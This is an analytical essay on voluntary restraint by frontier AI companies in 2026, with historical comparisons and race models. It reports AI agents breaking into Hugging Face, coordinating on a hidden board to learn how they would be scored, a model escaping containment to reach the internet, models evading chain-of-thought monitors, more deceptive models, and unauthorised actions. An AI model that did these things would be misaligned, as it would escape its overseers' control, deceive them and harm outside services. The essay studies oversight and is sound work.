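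Whether Google kept its commitments depends on what counts as a release. Under the White House commitments, it had promised to publish a safety report for each significant new public model. It launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and opened it to users of its free app within days, but didn't publish a safety report until mid-April, and that first report was rather thin. Google said that the March version was "experimental" and that it would publish the documentation when the model became generally available. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google said that it was keeping them and that outside testers had examined the model.

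Google published the report before the model became generally available in June, so Google was early by its own definition. But calling a model experimental does not make it safer, and anyone could have misused this one for weeks before the report appeared. The three-week delay did little harm, but a similar delay would matter more with a model that could help someone build a weapon.

xAI was simply late. It published a draft safety framework in February 2025 and promised a revised version within three months. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, pointed out in May that the deadline had passed without one. xAI released Grok 4, then its best model, in July, and published the final framework and a safety report for Grok 4 only in late August. Its safety adviser, Dan Hendrycks, said in the meantime that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. If so, the tests were done and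 the public just couldn't see the results.

Anthropic failed to apply one of its safeguards fully. In May 2025 it began using filters to stop Claude from helping anyone make a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not run on contractors' conversations until April 2026. The 133 million figure is the total number of those chats, not the number of dangerous ones. Contractors are also a smaller and better-known group than the general public, but Anthropic had said publicly that these protections were on.

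Outsiders know about the gap because Anthropic disclosed it in its August 2026 Risk Report. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credits the company with revealing alarming facts that it could have kept to itself, and says he had expected mistakes at least as bad. Such disclosures make it hard to compare companies fairly, because a company that never checked its contractors' traffic would have a cleaner record than Anthropic, which checked and reported what it found.

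### What METR saw at Anthropic

Anthropic's risk reports are self-assessments, in which the company gathers the evidence, interprets it and decides how much to publish. METR has reviewed parts of them five times since October 2025 and has sometimes disagreed with Anthropic. In a May 2026 review, METR (2026) did not think the February report adequately supported its conclusion about the risks of automated AI research. It found that a survey of how staff used the models provided little evidence, because the sample was small and because of how Anthropic had framed the questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report also relied substantially on unpublished internal tests and monitoring.

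The terms of these reviews have varied. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covers another part of the August report and relies only on Anthropic's internal version of it. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not, and it removed nothing.

METR had far better access for the two reviews it published on November 5. Its evaluators worked inside Anthropic between August 12 and October 29, for roughly the hours of two and a half full-time employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and saw internal data on computing power, staffing and AI use, as well as test scores for unreleased models. They didn't ask to try those models. Anthropic didn't pay METR but gave it free use of its AI, which METR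 used mostly to analyse data.

In August, Anthropic said in a public report that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic's threshold for automated research depends on progress doubling. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes what METR found in the private version of the report. Anthropic's central estimate there was just under two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

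Anthropic's public statement was true if the company's estimate was right, but it was misleading because it gave readers no idea how close the company thought it was to its own alarm threshold. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, and objected only to how much warning the public got.

METR's own estimate for October was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The public part of its evidence is a combined score from many benchmarks, which had been rising about 1.9 times as fast as in the earlier period. Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80%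 of the acceleration.

METR had stronger evidence than the benchmarks, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The redactions included estimates of how quickly Anthropic's training methods are improving and details of what might hold back progress, which would help readers judge whether the acceleration will continue.

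Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. His argument has some force, because if the evidence would teach rivals how to speed up, publishing it could undermine a slowdown. But Anthropic would have a commercial reason to hide the same material even if it had no safety reason, and outsiders can't tell which reason was behind a given redaction.

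They could tell more if someone with no stake in Anthropic saw the full text. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Congress should ask to see it and subpoena the company if necessary.

METR disclosed that one member of its team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict checked this person's work. METR also acknowledged that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. That risk gives an evaluator a reason to go easy on the company it is reviewing, even if the company doesn't pay it.

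Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, before METR had reached a conclusion on it. The same kind of check would show whether OpenAI kept its 20% pledge. Anthropic's decision suggests that even an unusually open company prefers not to have this division measured.

### The pause in gene-splicing research

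People who think AI companies could restrain themselves often mention Asilomar, the Californian conference centre where biologists met in February 1975 to discuss the dangers of moving genes between species. A pause in some of this research had begun the previous July, when Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone experiments that gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. They worried that such bacteria might escape from a laboratory and spread.

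Scientists seem to have observed the pause, although nobody could force them to. At Asilomar, about 150 people agreed to end it and match precautions to the risk. Scientists could do the safer experiments in ordinary laboratories, and riskier ones in sealed facilities with weakened bacteria that could not survive outside. They would not do the most dangerous ones at all. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of American biology, turned this approach into rules for the research it funded. It loosened them a few years later, when the early fears turned out to be exaggerated.

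This is an example of experts voluntarily stopping promising work, but it was an easy case. The field was small, and most of its members worked at universities and depended on public money. The scientists had asked for a short delay in a few well-defined experiments, and few people stood to make a fortune from the work. Genentech, the first big company to use the technique, wasn't founded until April 1976.

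The restraint weakened once there was more to gain. In 1977 scientists at the University of California, San Francisco, who were racing a Harvard team to isolate the gene for insulin, used a DNA carrier that the authorities had not yet certified. They said they had misunderstood its status, destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved carrier. In a 2008 retrospective in Nature, Berg advised scientists to settle such questions as early as possible, because once companies dominate a field "it will simply be too late".

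### The chemical industry's Responsible Care

Responsible Care is a closer comparison because it was a promise made by companies. In December 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The plant belonged to a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide, and the leak damaged the whole chemical industry's reputation. In 1988 the industry's main American trade association adopted Responsible Care, a set of principles and codes of practice on matters such as pollution and accident prevention, and required every member to sign up.

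Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary environmental and safety program, in a study published in 2000. American plants have had to report their toxic releases to the government since 1987, so the two management scholars could compare members with chemical companies that had never joined. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and adjusted for plant size and type of business.

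Between 1987 and 1996, members did not clean up faster than non-members and, if anything, improved more slowly. Companies that polluted more than others in their type of business were also more likely to join. King and Lenox blamed the lack of sanctions. In those years no outsider verified that members followed the codes, and the association did not expel companies that ignored them. A company could therefore benefit from the programme's reputation while leaving the work to other members.

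Later research supports the finding. In 2013 Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger estimated that joining had raised plants' toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme. But they also found that members had far fewer industrial accidents. One possible reason for the difference is that an explosion damages the company's own plant and injures its workers, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours. If that is right, AI companies are probably more likely to keep promises that protect their own business, such as stopping a model from deleting customers' files, than promises that protect everyone else from a rare disaster.

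The chemical industry tightened its programme in the 2000s by requiring members to have outsiders certify their management systems. AI companies are taking a similar step under the White House Accord, in which they agreed to hire auditors. But an auditor of management systems checks whether a company follows its procedures, so a company with weak procedures can still pass.

### The nuclear operators' institute

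In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident released little radiation, but it frightened the public, and a presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence. That December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company that ran a nuclear plant joined.

INPO sends a team of experts, many of them from other utilities, to each plant about every two years. The team watches how the staff work, looks for weaknesses and grades the plant. INPO keeps the results from the public but shares the grades at a yearly meeting of chief executives, so the head of a badly run plant has to face colleagues who know about it. Joseph Rees titled his standard history of the institute *Hostages of Each Other* because another accident anywhere could have shut down the whole industry.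 The industry's own insurer also took INPO's grades into account when it set premiums.

American reactors did become much more reliable. In 1980 a typical reactor shut itself down unexpectedly about seven times a year, and by the late 2000s most went a full year without doing so. INPO doesn't deserve all the credit, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the government's regulator, also became much stricter after Three Mile Island.

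The case of Peach Bottom, another plant in Pennsylvania, shows how much the institute's influence depended on that regulator. INPO had criticised the plant for years without getting its management to change much. In March 1987 the commission learned that operators had been sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut down. INPO then told the company, in harsh terms, that its senior management was to blame, and the two top executives left the following year.

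Even together, INPO and the commission sometimes missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large cavity into the reactor's steel lid, which neither had noticed.

### Which conditions do AI companies meet?

| Condition | Gene-splicing, 1974–75 | Responsible Care, 1990s | Nuclear operators | Frontier AI, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
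| Someone independent inspects members' conduct | No, but scientists had to publish to get credit | No | Yes, at every plant | At some companies, on the companies' terms |
| Breaking a promise is expensive | Somewhat; colleagues and funders would object | No | Yes, through peers, the insurer and the regulator | Rarely |
| Everyone who matters takes part | Nearly | No | Yes | No; Chinese developers have not signed the accord |
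| Restraint costs members little business | Yes | No | Mostly | No |
| One member's failure hurts them all | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |

Competition is probably the largest difference between AI and nuclear power. In the 1980s most American utilities had a local monopoly, and regulators generally let them pass reasonable costs on to customers. A utility could spend a month fixing a reactor without losing customers to its neighbors, whereas an AI company that took a month to fix a model might lose some to competitors. Utilities could also share safety lessons without losing an advantage, but Anthropic told METR that its most informative evidence would help its rivals.

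AI companies share some of the utilities' sense that one company's failure could hurt them all, since an incident worse than the Hugging Face break-in could lead to harsh laws for the whole industry. But they might also gain when a rival is embarrassed, because its customers can switch to them.

Secrecy alone does not necessarily make such a scheme fail. INPO's reports are about as confidential as the evidence METR saw, and the institute's defenders think that operators speak more freely as a result. But INPO's grades went to an insurer that could raise premiums, and a regulator that could close a plant had its own inspectors on site. METR can publish its opinion, minus whatever Anthropic removes, but must rely on others to act on it.

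AI companies would also find it harder to agree on what to measure. Anyone can count reactor shutdowns or the tonnes of a chemical that leave a plant. After eleven weeks inside Anthropic, METR could say only that progress had sped up by a factor of between 1.3 and 3. An institute for AI would have to start with things that are simpler to count, such as escapes from test environments, safeguards switched off, and safety reports published after the model's release.

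The nuclear utilities set up their institute within nine months of Three Mile Island. Less than five months have passed since the AI companies' own scare at the end of July, and so far they have agreed to hire auditors and hold meetings. None has yet proposed a system like the utilities', in which engineers from other companies inspect each company's work every two years and the grade is announced at a meeting of chief executives.

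## When have companies held back, and what did it cost them?

A government regulator shut down Peach Bottom, but AI companies have mostly decided for themselves when to hold something back. The best-documented cases come from OpenAI and Anthropic, mostly from 2026.

### Early restricted releases

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write several paragraphs of plausible text. OpenAI feared people would use it to produce fake news and spam, so at first it published only a version less than a tenth of the size. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November. OpenAI lost little money, since it had no product to sell, but many researchers accused it of exaggerating the danger to get attention.

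OpenAI held back the full-size GPT-2 for almost nine months. In August, before the release, two students at Brown University published their own copy, which they thought anyone could train for about $50,000. When OpenAI released the original, it wrote that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay may have given people time to prepare, or GPT-2 may never have been very dangerous.

Anthropic may have lost much more by delaying a release in 2022. It trained the first version of Claude that spring and, as it explained in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), used the model for safety research instead of releasing it. In November OpenAI released ChatGPT, which quickly became the best-known AI product. Anthropic released Claude the following March. Nobody knows how many of ChatGPT's users Claude would have attracted if it had come out first, but this is the clearest example of how a company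 could lose a market by waiting.

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic kept from general release in April 2026, was far better at hacking than either of those models. Amodei wrote that it "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape". Anthropic gave up sales to the general public but kept using the model in its own research. Less than five months later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which can also find unknown security flaws and exploit them. OpenAI at first limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers, much as Anthropic had restricted Mythos. A restricted release can therefore give defenders a few months to fix security flaws before similar models spread.

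### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI staff told a security conference on August 5, 2026, that the agents that broke into Hugging Face that July had worked together for months beforehand, leaving each other notes on a message board that no employee knew about (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). The agents also broke into four other services. METR investigated in August and found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be mainly trying to find out how OpenAI would score the test they were taking.

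Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, told Fortune that watching agents' logs closely was "101 of agent monitoring". OpenAI said it had always monitored its agents closely, but only in the work it considered riskiest.

### OpenAI's summer pause

OpenAI then stopped several kinds of work for different lengths of time:

- Immediately after the break-in, it stopped running its best models on research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored a limited way to run code fairly quickly, then reviewed the remaining jobs one by one.
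- For two weeks it stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release.
- It held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run until August 28.
- It was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on September 1.

Smaller-scale training, other research and work on products continued throughout.

OpenAI decided all this itself, although its own rules left it less choice than usual. On August 7 it concluded that Astra might be "Critical" for cybersecurity, and its framework required it to slow development until it had suitable safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A White House official said OpenAI had volunteered its plans to the administration. By August 18, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was rewriting the framework, which meant it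 could change the rule that had slowed it down.

OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". That is hard to reconcile with its *Path to Astra* (2026), which reports that the company paused certain training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in to harden its training systems. The break-in was clearly a major reason for the new safeguards, though it may not have been the only one.

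OpenAI restarted the large run after putting new safety and security requirements in place, including stronger barriers between its research computers and the internet and monitoring of far more of its agents' work. It also wanted better evidence that its models would respect limits, so it gave models the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had led to the break-in, along with a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of doing the work. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, attempted an attack in 56% of the tests when OpenAI left off its usual safeguards, while Astra never attempted one.

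This is encouraging, but OpenAI designed and ran the test itself, and it also reported less reassuring results. Its monitors rely partly on a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it acts. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra on September 3, Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes there and less likely to include anything incriminating. It could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when researchers asked it to carry out sabotage. OpenAI stresses that these results come mostly from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often overall. Still, the model OpenAI released is harder to monitor, even though the company spent much of the pause expanding its monitoring.

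OpenAI said the security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. Experts told Fortune that the computing power used to investigate the break-in probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. Even the higher figure is about what Anthropic pays SpaceX for nine hours of computing power. The new monitoring may cost more over time, because that expense continues after a pause ends. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers.

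The break-in also had negative consequences, including a Senate investigation. A company deciding whether to pause or carry on should consider those too.

Outsiders had little way to check the pause. When OpenAI announced it on August 18, it had not yet published a full technical account of the incident. Embedded evaluators could have confirmed which runs had stopped, but OpenAI did not publish *Our first phase of embedded assessments* until November 16. That document lists METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the first assessors.

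### What Anthropic was doing meanwhile

On August 14, Anthropic said that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its new 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Around the start of September, however, it revealed that it had paused training of some unreleased models for several weeks. Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) attributes the pause to two incidents reported in late July, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions.

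Anthropic's August statement was conditional, so it does not strictly contradict the later one. But few readers would have guessed from it that the company had paused anything that summer. The secrecy matters because pausing seems to put a company at a greater disadvantage when its rivals appear to be going ahead. OpenAI and Anthropic may have held back some training at about the same time, each believing it was losing ground to the other.

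OpenAI also restricted a model inside the company that summer, according to its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*. Some staff had been given access to the model, which was built to work on long tasks, and it failed in ways that the tests before internal use had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on those failures, added monitoring that follows a whole task, and then restored limited access. This is one of the few public cases in which a company paused its own use of a model, which is harder for outsiders to notice than a withheld product.

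### OpenAI's second pause

On September 20, about three weeks after the large run restarted, another OpenAI research model got out of a restricted training environment. It used a configuration error to reach the internet and consulted an outside chatbot about a research question.

This time, the monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The procedure OpenAI had announced in August required staff to pause the run within 30 minutes of the alert unless they could show that it was a false alarm.

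OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models and stopped running them with tools. It resumed on October 1, so the pause lasted at most eleven days. By then it had cut off internet access for frontier training and assigned teams of AI agents to try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before restarting, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

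The pause did some good outside OpenAI, because the agents also found a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that much of the web uses, and its developers have since published a fix. OpenAI lost at least one training run, because it chose to start again with better alignment methods rather than continue training the model that had escaped.

OpenAI gave this account on October 23, three weeks after training resumed. A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research had published a review of OpenAI's internal systems that they conducted earlier in the year. One of the weaknesses they found could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors.

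### GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, while that suspension was still in force, OpenAI also announced that it would delay GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, but OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was also more deceptive.

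Persistence is much of what customers pay for in an agent, so OpenAI was holding back an improvement it could have sold. No public break-in by this model had forced the decision, although the company was under heavy scrutiny after its other incidents and its president was due at the White House the next day. The decision suggests that pre-release tests can lead a company to withhold a product it would like to sell.

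OpenAI released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, about a month after it had planned to release the shelved version. In the meantime, Anthropic published the safety documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2. A month without a new model is a real disadvantage in this market, but OpenAI kept selling GPT-6 Astra and doesn't seem to have suffered lasting damage.

### Anthropic's steps of November 30

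On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Johnson had described this as a delayed release, but pretraining happens long before release. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), Anthropic wanted the time mainly to improve its models' alignment and protect their weights from theft. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

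Anthropic moved staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). That number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were. It had also postponed the full internal use of one frontier model and recently paused the general release of new ones.

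Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of each other. He has a point if the delay carries through to the finished model, but it might not, because researchers can keep improving their methods while they wait and then make better use of the chips in January.

Investors didn't seem to mind. Anthropic's shares had fallen below their $83 offer price the week before, but were up about 8% at $98.85 in early trading on the day of the announcement. Many other things move a share price, so one morning's trading is only weak evidence against the idea that shareholders will punish any delay.

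Anthropic's other step was a waiting period. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research meant to make later models more capable. It can still use older models for that research and the new one for other work, such as studying its safety. Amodei called the wait an experiment and "a first small step towards a speed limit", and said Anthropic might lengthen it.

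Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes a law that would require every frontier developer to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days at first and let a government agency extend the wait substantially. Anthropic's own wait is between a sixth and a quarter of that initial period. The difference is a rough guide to how much delay the company will accept while its rivals remain free to continue.

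### Are 14 days enough?

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, thinks the offer is almost worthless. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he imagines that recursive self-improvement takes off and that Anthropic loses the ability to stop its AI after six more generations of Claude. If each generation brings one 14-day wait, and research stops completely during it, the waits add up to 84 days. Häggström thinks humanity would then get less than three extra months before a likely catastrophe. He considers even this generous, because the point of no return could come in fewer than six generations.

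The sum probably overstates the delay, because research would continue during each wait. Suppose staff work twice as fast with the new model as with the old one. In a 14-day wait, they would still do work that would have taken seven days with the new model, so Anthropic would lose only seven days per generation, or 42 days over six generations. If the new model is only slightly more useful than the old one, the delay would be even shorter.

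Häggström's calculation, however, includes only the length of the delay, not what people do during it. If Anthropic studies each new model carefully before letting it shape the next, it may catch a dangerous fault before it passes to the next model. Catching even one could make a two-week delay valuable. But two weeks could also be too short. OpenAI's long-running model showed new kinds of failure only when staff began using it, so a fault might not appear until after the delay ends.

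The sum is also little help in predicting what happens if AI research becomes extremely fast. If every generation has to help build the next, a 14-day wait allows at most 26 generations a year, however quickly the AI works. A wait of 60 to 90 days would allow four to six. Even a 14-day wait would therefore rule out the most extreme scenario, in which one model builds its successor overnight, if Anthropic kept to it. It would have very little effect at today's speed, when new generations take months.

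With Amodei's longer waits, Häggström's method would give between 360 and 540 days. The pretraining delay adds at least six weeks, though it has happened only once so far. Häggström's main complaint is that Anthropic has other options, including giving up the project, and these additions don't address that. He thinks a company that may be about to destroy the world should take any chance to delay, whatever its rivals do.

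Amodei believes that companies can build AI safely, and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. He considers stopping or pausing AI development as a whole "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build it first. Fourteen days can reasonably look like a start to someone who shares that view, but will seem absurdly small to someone who expects catastrophe.

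Verifying that Anthropic has waited will also be difficult. The company decides which models advance the frontier and which research counts as improving capabilities, and a tool that helps with safety research may also help with capabilities research. Its embedded evaluators are probably the only outsiders who could tell whether staff had followed the rule.

### The cases compared

| Case | What the company held back | How long | Who decided | Who could check | Known cost | What rivals did |
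|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Release of the full model | Almost nine months | OpenAI | Anyone | Accusations of hype | Students published a copy |
| First Claude, 2022 | Release | About a year | Anthropic | Anyone, for the release | Possibly a large share of the market | OpenAI released ChatGPT |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | General release | From April | Anthropic | Anyone, for the release | Some sales | OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September |
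| OpenAI's long-running model, summer 2026 | Internal use | Until it had new tests and monitoring | OpenAI | No known outsider | Lost use of the model | No known response |
| OpenAI after Hugging Face | Some training, evaluation and internal use | Two weeks for some training; the largest run until August 28 | OpenAI, partly under its own framework | No known outsider | Perhaps $4–15 million to investigate; continuing monitoring costs | Anthropic also paused some training |
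| Anthropic, summer 2026 | Training of some unreleased models | Several weeks | Anthropic | No known outsider | No known figure | OpenAI also paused some training |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Training, evaluation and tool use of its best models | At most eleven days | OpenAI | No known outsider | At least one training run | No known pause |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Release | Replaced in November | OpenAI | Anyone, for the release | About a month without a new model | Anthropic documented Claude Mythos 5.2 |
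| Anthropic's next model | Pretraining | At least six weeks | Anthropic | Embedded evaluators | No known figure | Too early to tell |
| Anthropic's waiting period | Use of new models to improve later ones | 14 days per model | Anthropic | Embedded evaluators | No known figure | Too early to tell |

Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that sets it back in the near term, and sometimes doesn't. The cases support a similar judgment of OpenAI.

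These cases show that a frontier company can choose to delay its work and stay in business. The delays of 2026 were mostly short, and several followed an incident that had already embarrassed the company. The longest known delays, in 2019 and 2022, affected releases when the companies had little revenue to lose. No company has yet stopped training its best models long enough to find out whether a rival would overtake it.

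## Would one company's pause slow the field?

To predict what a longer pause would do, people have to rely on economic models, simple arithmetic and rough estimates of how far apart the companies are. These mostly suggest that if only the leading company stopped, a rival would reach the same point a few months later.

### Why companies fear slowing down alone

In this hypothetical, two companies, A and B, can each race or slow down. The table gives each company's score for every outcome, from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), with A's score first.

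| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A does better by racing whatever B does. If B slows down, A can take B's customers by racing. If B races, A would lose customers by slowing down and still face the danger. The same reasoning applies to B, so both race and score 2, although both would have scored 3 if they had slowed down together.

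This is a prisoner's dilemma, as Axios called the AI companies' position in July 2026. Leo Gao, an OpenAI employee who had signed that month's statement on pacing, wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race."

But the table's numbers may be wrong. Suppose A's leaders think a race could kill everyone even if they win. Racing while B slows might then be worth only 2.5 to them, less than the 3 they would get if both slowed. A would now slow down if it were sure B would too. Hassabis's remark at Davos that he would support a pause if everyone joined fits this version better, since in a prisoner's dilemma he would want to keep going after the others had stopped. So does a comment by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, quoted by Axios, that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd once one internalizes the seriousness of the stakes".

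*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that people overestimate the benefits of winning and that racing makes opponents more likely to race, so racing may not be in anyone's interest, even without an agreement to stop.

If each company would willingly stop once the others did, they mainly need to trust one another and see what the others are doing, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma they also need someone to punish cheats. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can't restart once they stop, and that aren't sure whether the other is the kind that never stops. When trust is low, they always race until disaster strikes. When it is moderate, they might stop immediately or race to disaster, depending on what each expects. When it is high, two sensible companies are very unlikely to race forever.

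Detecting sooner that a rival has stopped doesn't always help. At moderate levels of trust, quick detection can tempt each company to wait for the other to stop first, since it loses less by waiting.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides a little experimental evidence. Pairs of volunteers repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. Their unsafe choices had more to do with early habits, their opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind than with a general taste for risk. Chief executives may behave differently from volunteers in a game, but they probably fear falling behind at least as much.

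### Racing to the precipice

The best-known model of an AI race is more than a decade old. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, asked how much safety a team would give up in order to finish first. Their model works as follows:

- There are *n* teams trying to build the first powerful AI.
- Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*. It chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
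- The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All the teams then choose the same level of safety, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one of them cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than losing, so it gains *εse*/*μ*. But it also makes its own AI more dangerous, which costs it *ε*/*n*, because this matters only if it wins. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

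*se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *μ*/(*en*)

If that comes to more than 1, the teams choose complete safety.

When *μ* = 1, giving up all precautions helps a team as much as moving from the bottom of the capability range to the top. The formulas then give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
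| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity between them both make disaster more likely here. But adding teams can reduce the risk if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team seldom wins against many competitors.

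Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that teams in their model are safest when nobody knows who is ahead, because teams that know can see when taking a little more risk would help them win. If every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, so the leader is more careful when its lead is bigger or its rival is friendlier. For example, a leader that is 0.25 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.25 when enmity is at its maximum and 0.5 when enmity is half that.

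The model's main weakness is that each team chooses once. Nobody can slow down, watch what the others do and then decide again.

### What changes when companies can respond

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a constant rate *g*, on a scale where a company's top speed is 1. Disaster becomes possible only when the more advanced company gets ahead of safety knowledge. A company's own progress raises its profits at rate *α*, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate *β*.

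What happens depends on *λ*, roughly the danger per unit of time from racing:

- If *λ* is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the companies can't sustain a safe pace, and racing is the stable outcome.
- If *λ* is between that and (1 − *g*)*α*, they could settle into racing or into pacing.
- If *λ* is higher still, they can sustain pacing, and racing regardless of everything is no longer stable.

If *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If safety research speeds up to *g* = 0.9, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so the companies will pace themselves at a much lower level of danger. Funding safety research might therefore make a slowdown easier to sustain as well as make models safer.

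A lone pause can work in this model. The leader waits, the follower races until it catches up, and then both advance only as fast as safety allows. The leader loses its lead but isn't overtaken, because the follower also fears disaster. This depends on the follower slowing down once it catches up. If the leader thinks the follower will race whatever happens, and the danger is moderate, the leader does better by racing too.

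Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. When companies can't see each other's models until release, one that cheats can build a lead before the others respond. At moderate danger, pacing survives only if that delay is short enough. This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who find ignorance safest, but in their model a team that sees a rival cheating can't respond. Real companies make these decisions repeatedly, so the later model is probably the better guide. Under that model, the secrecy around the summer's pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic also looks more harmful.

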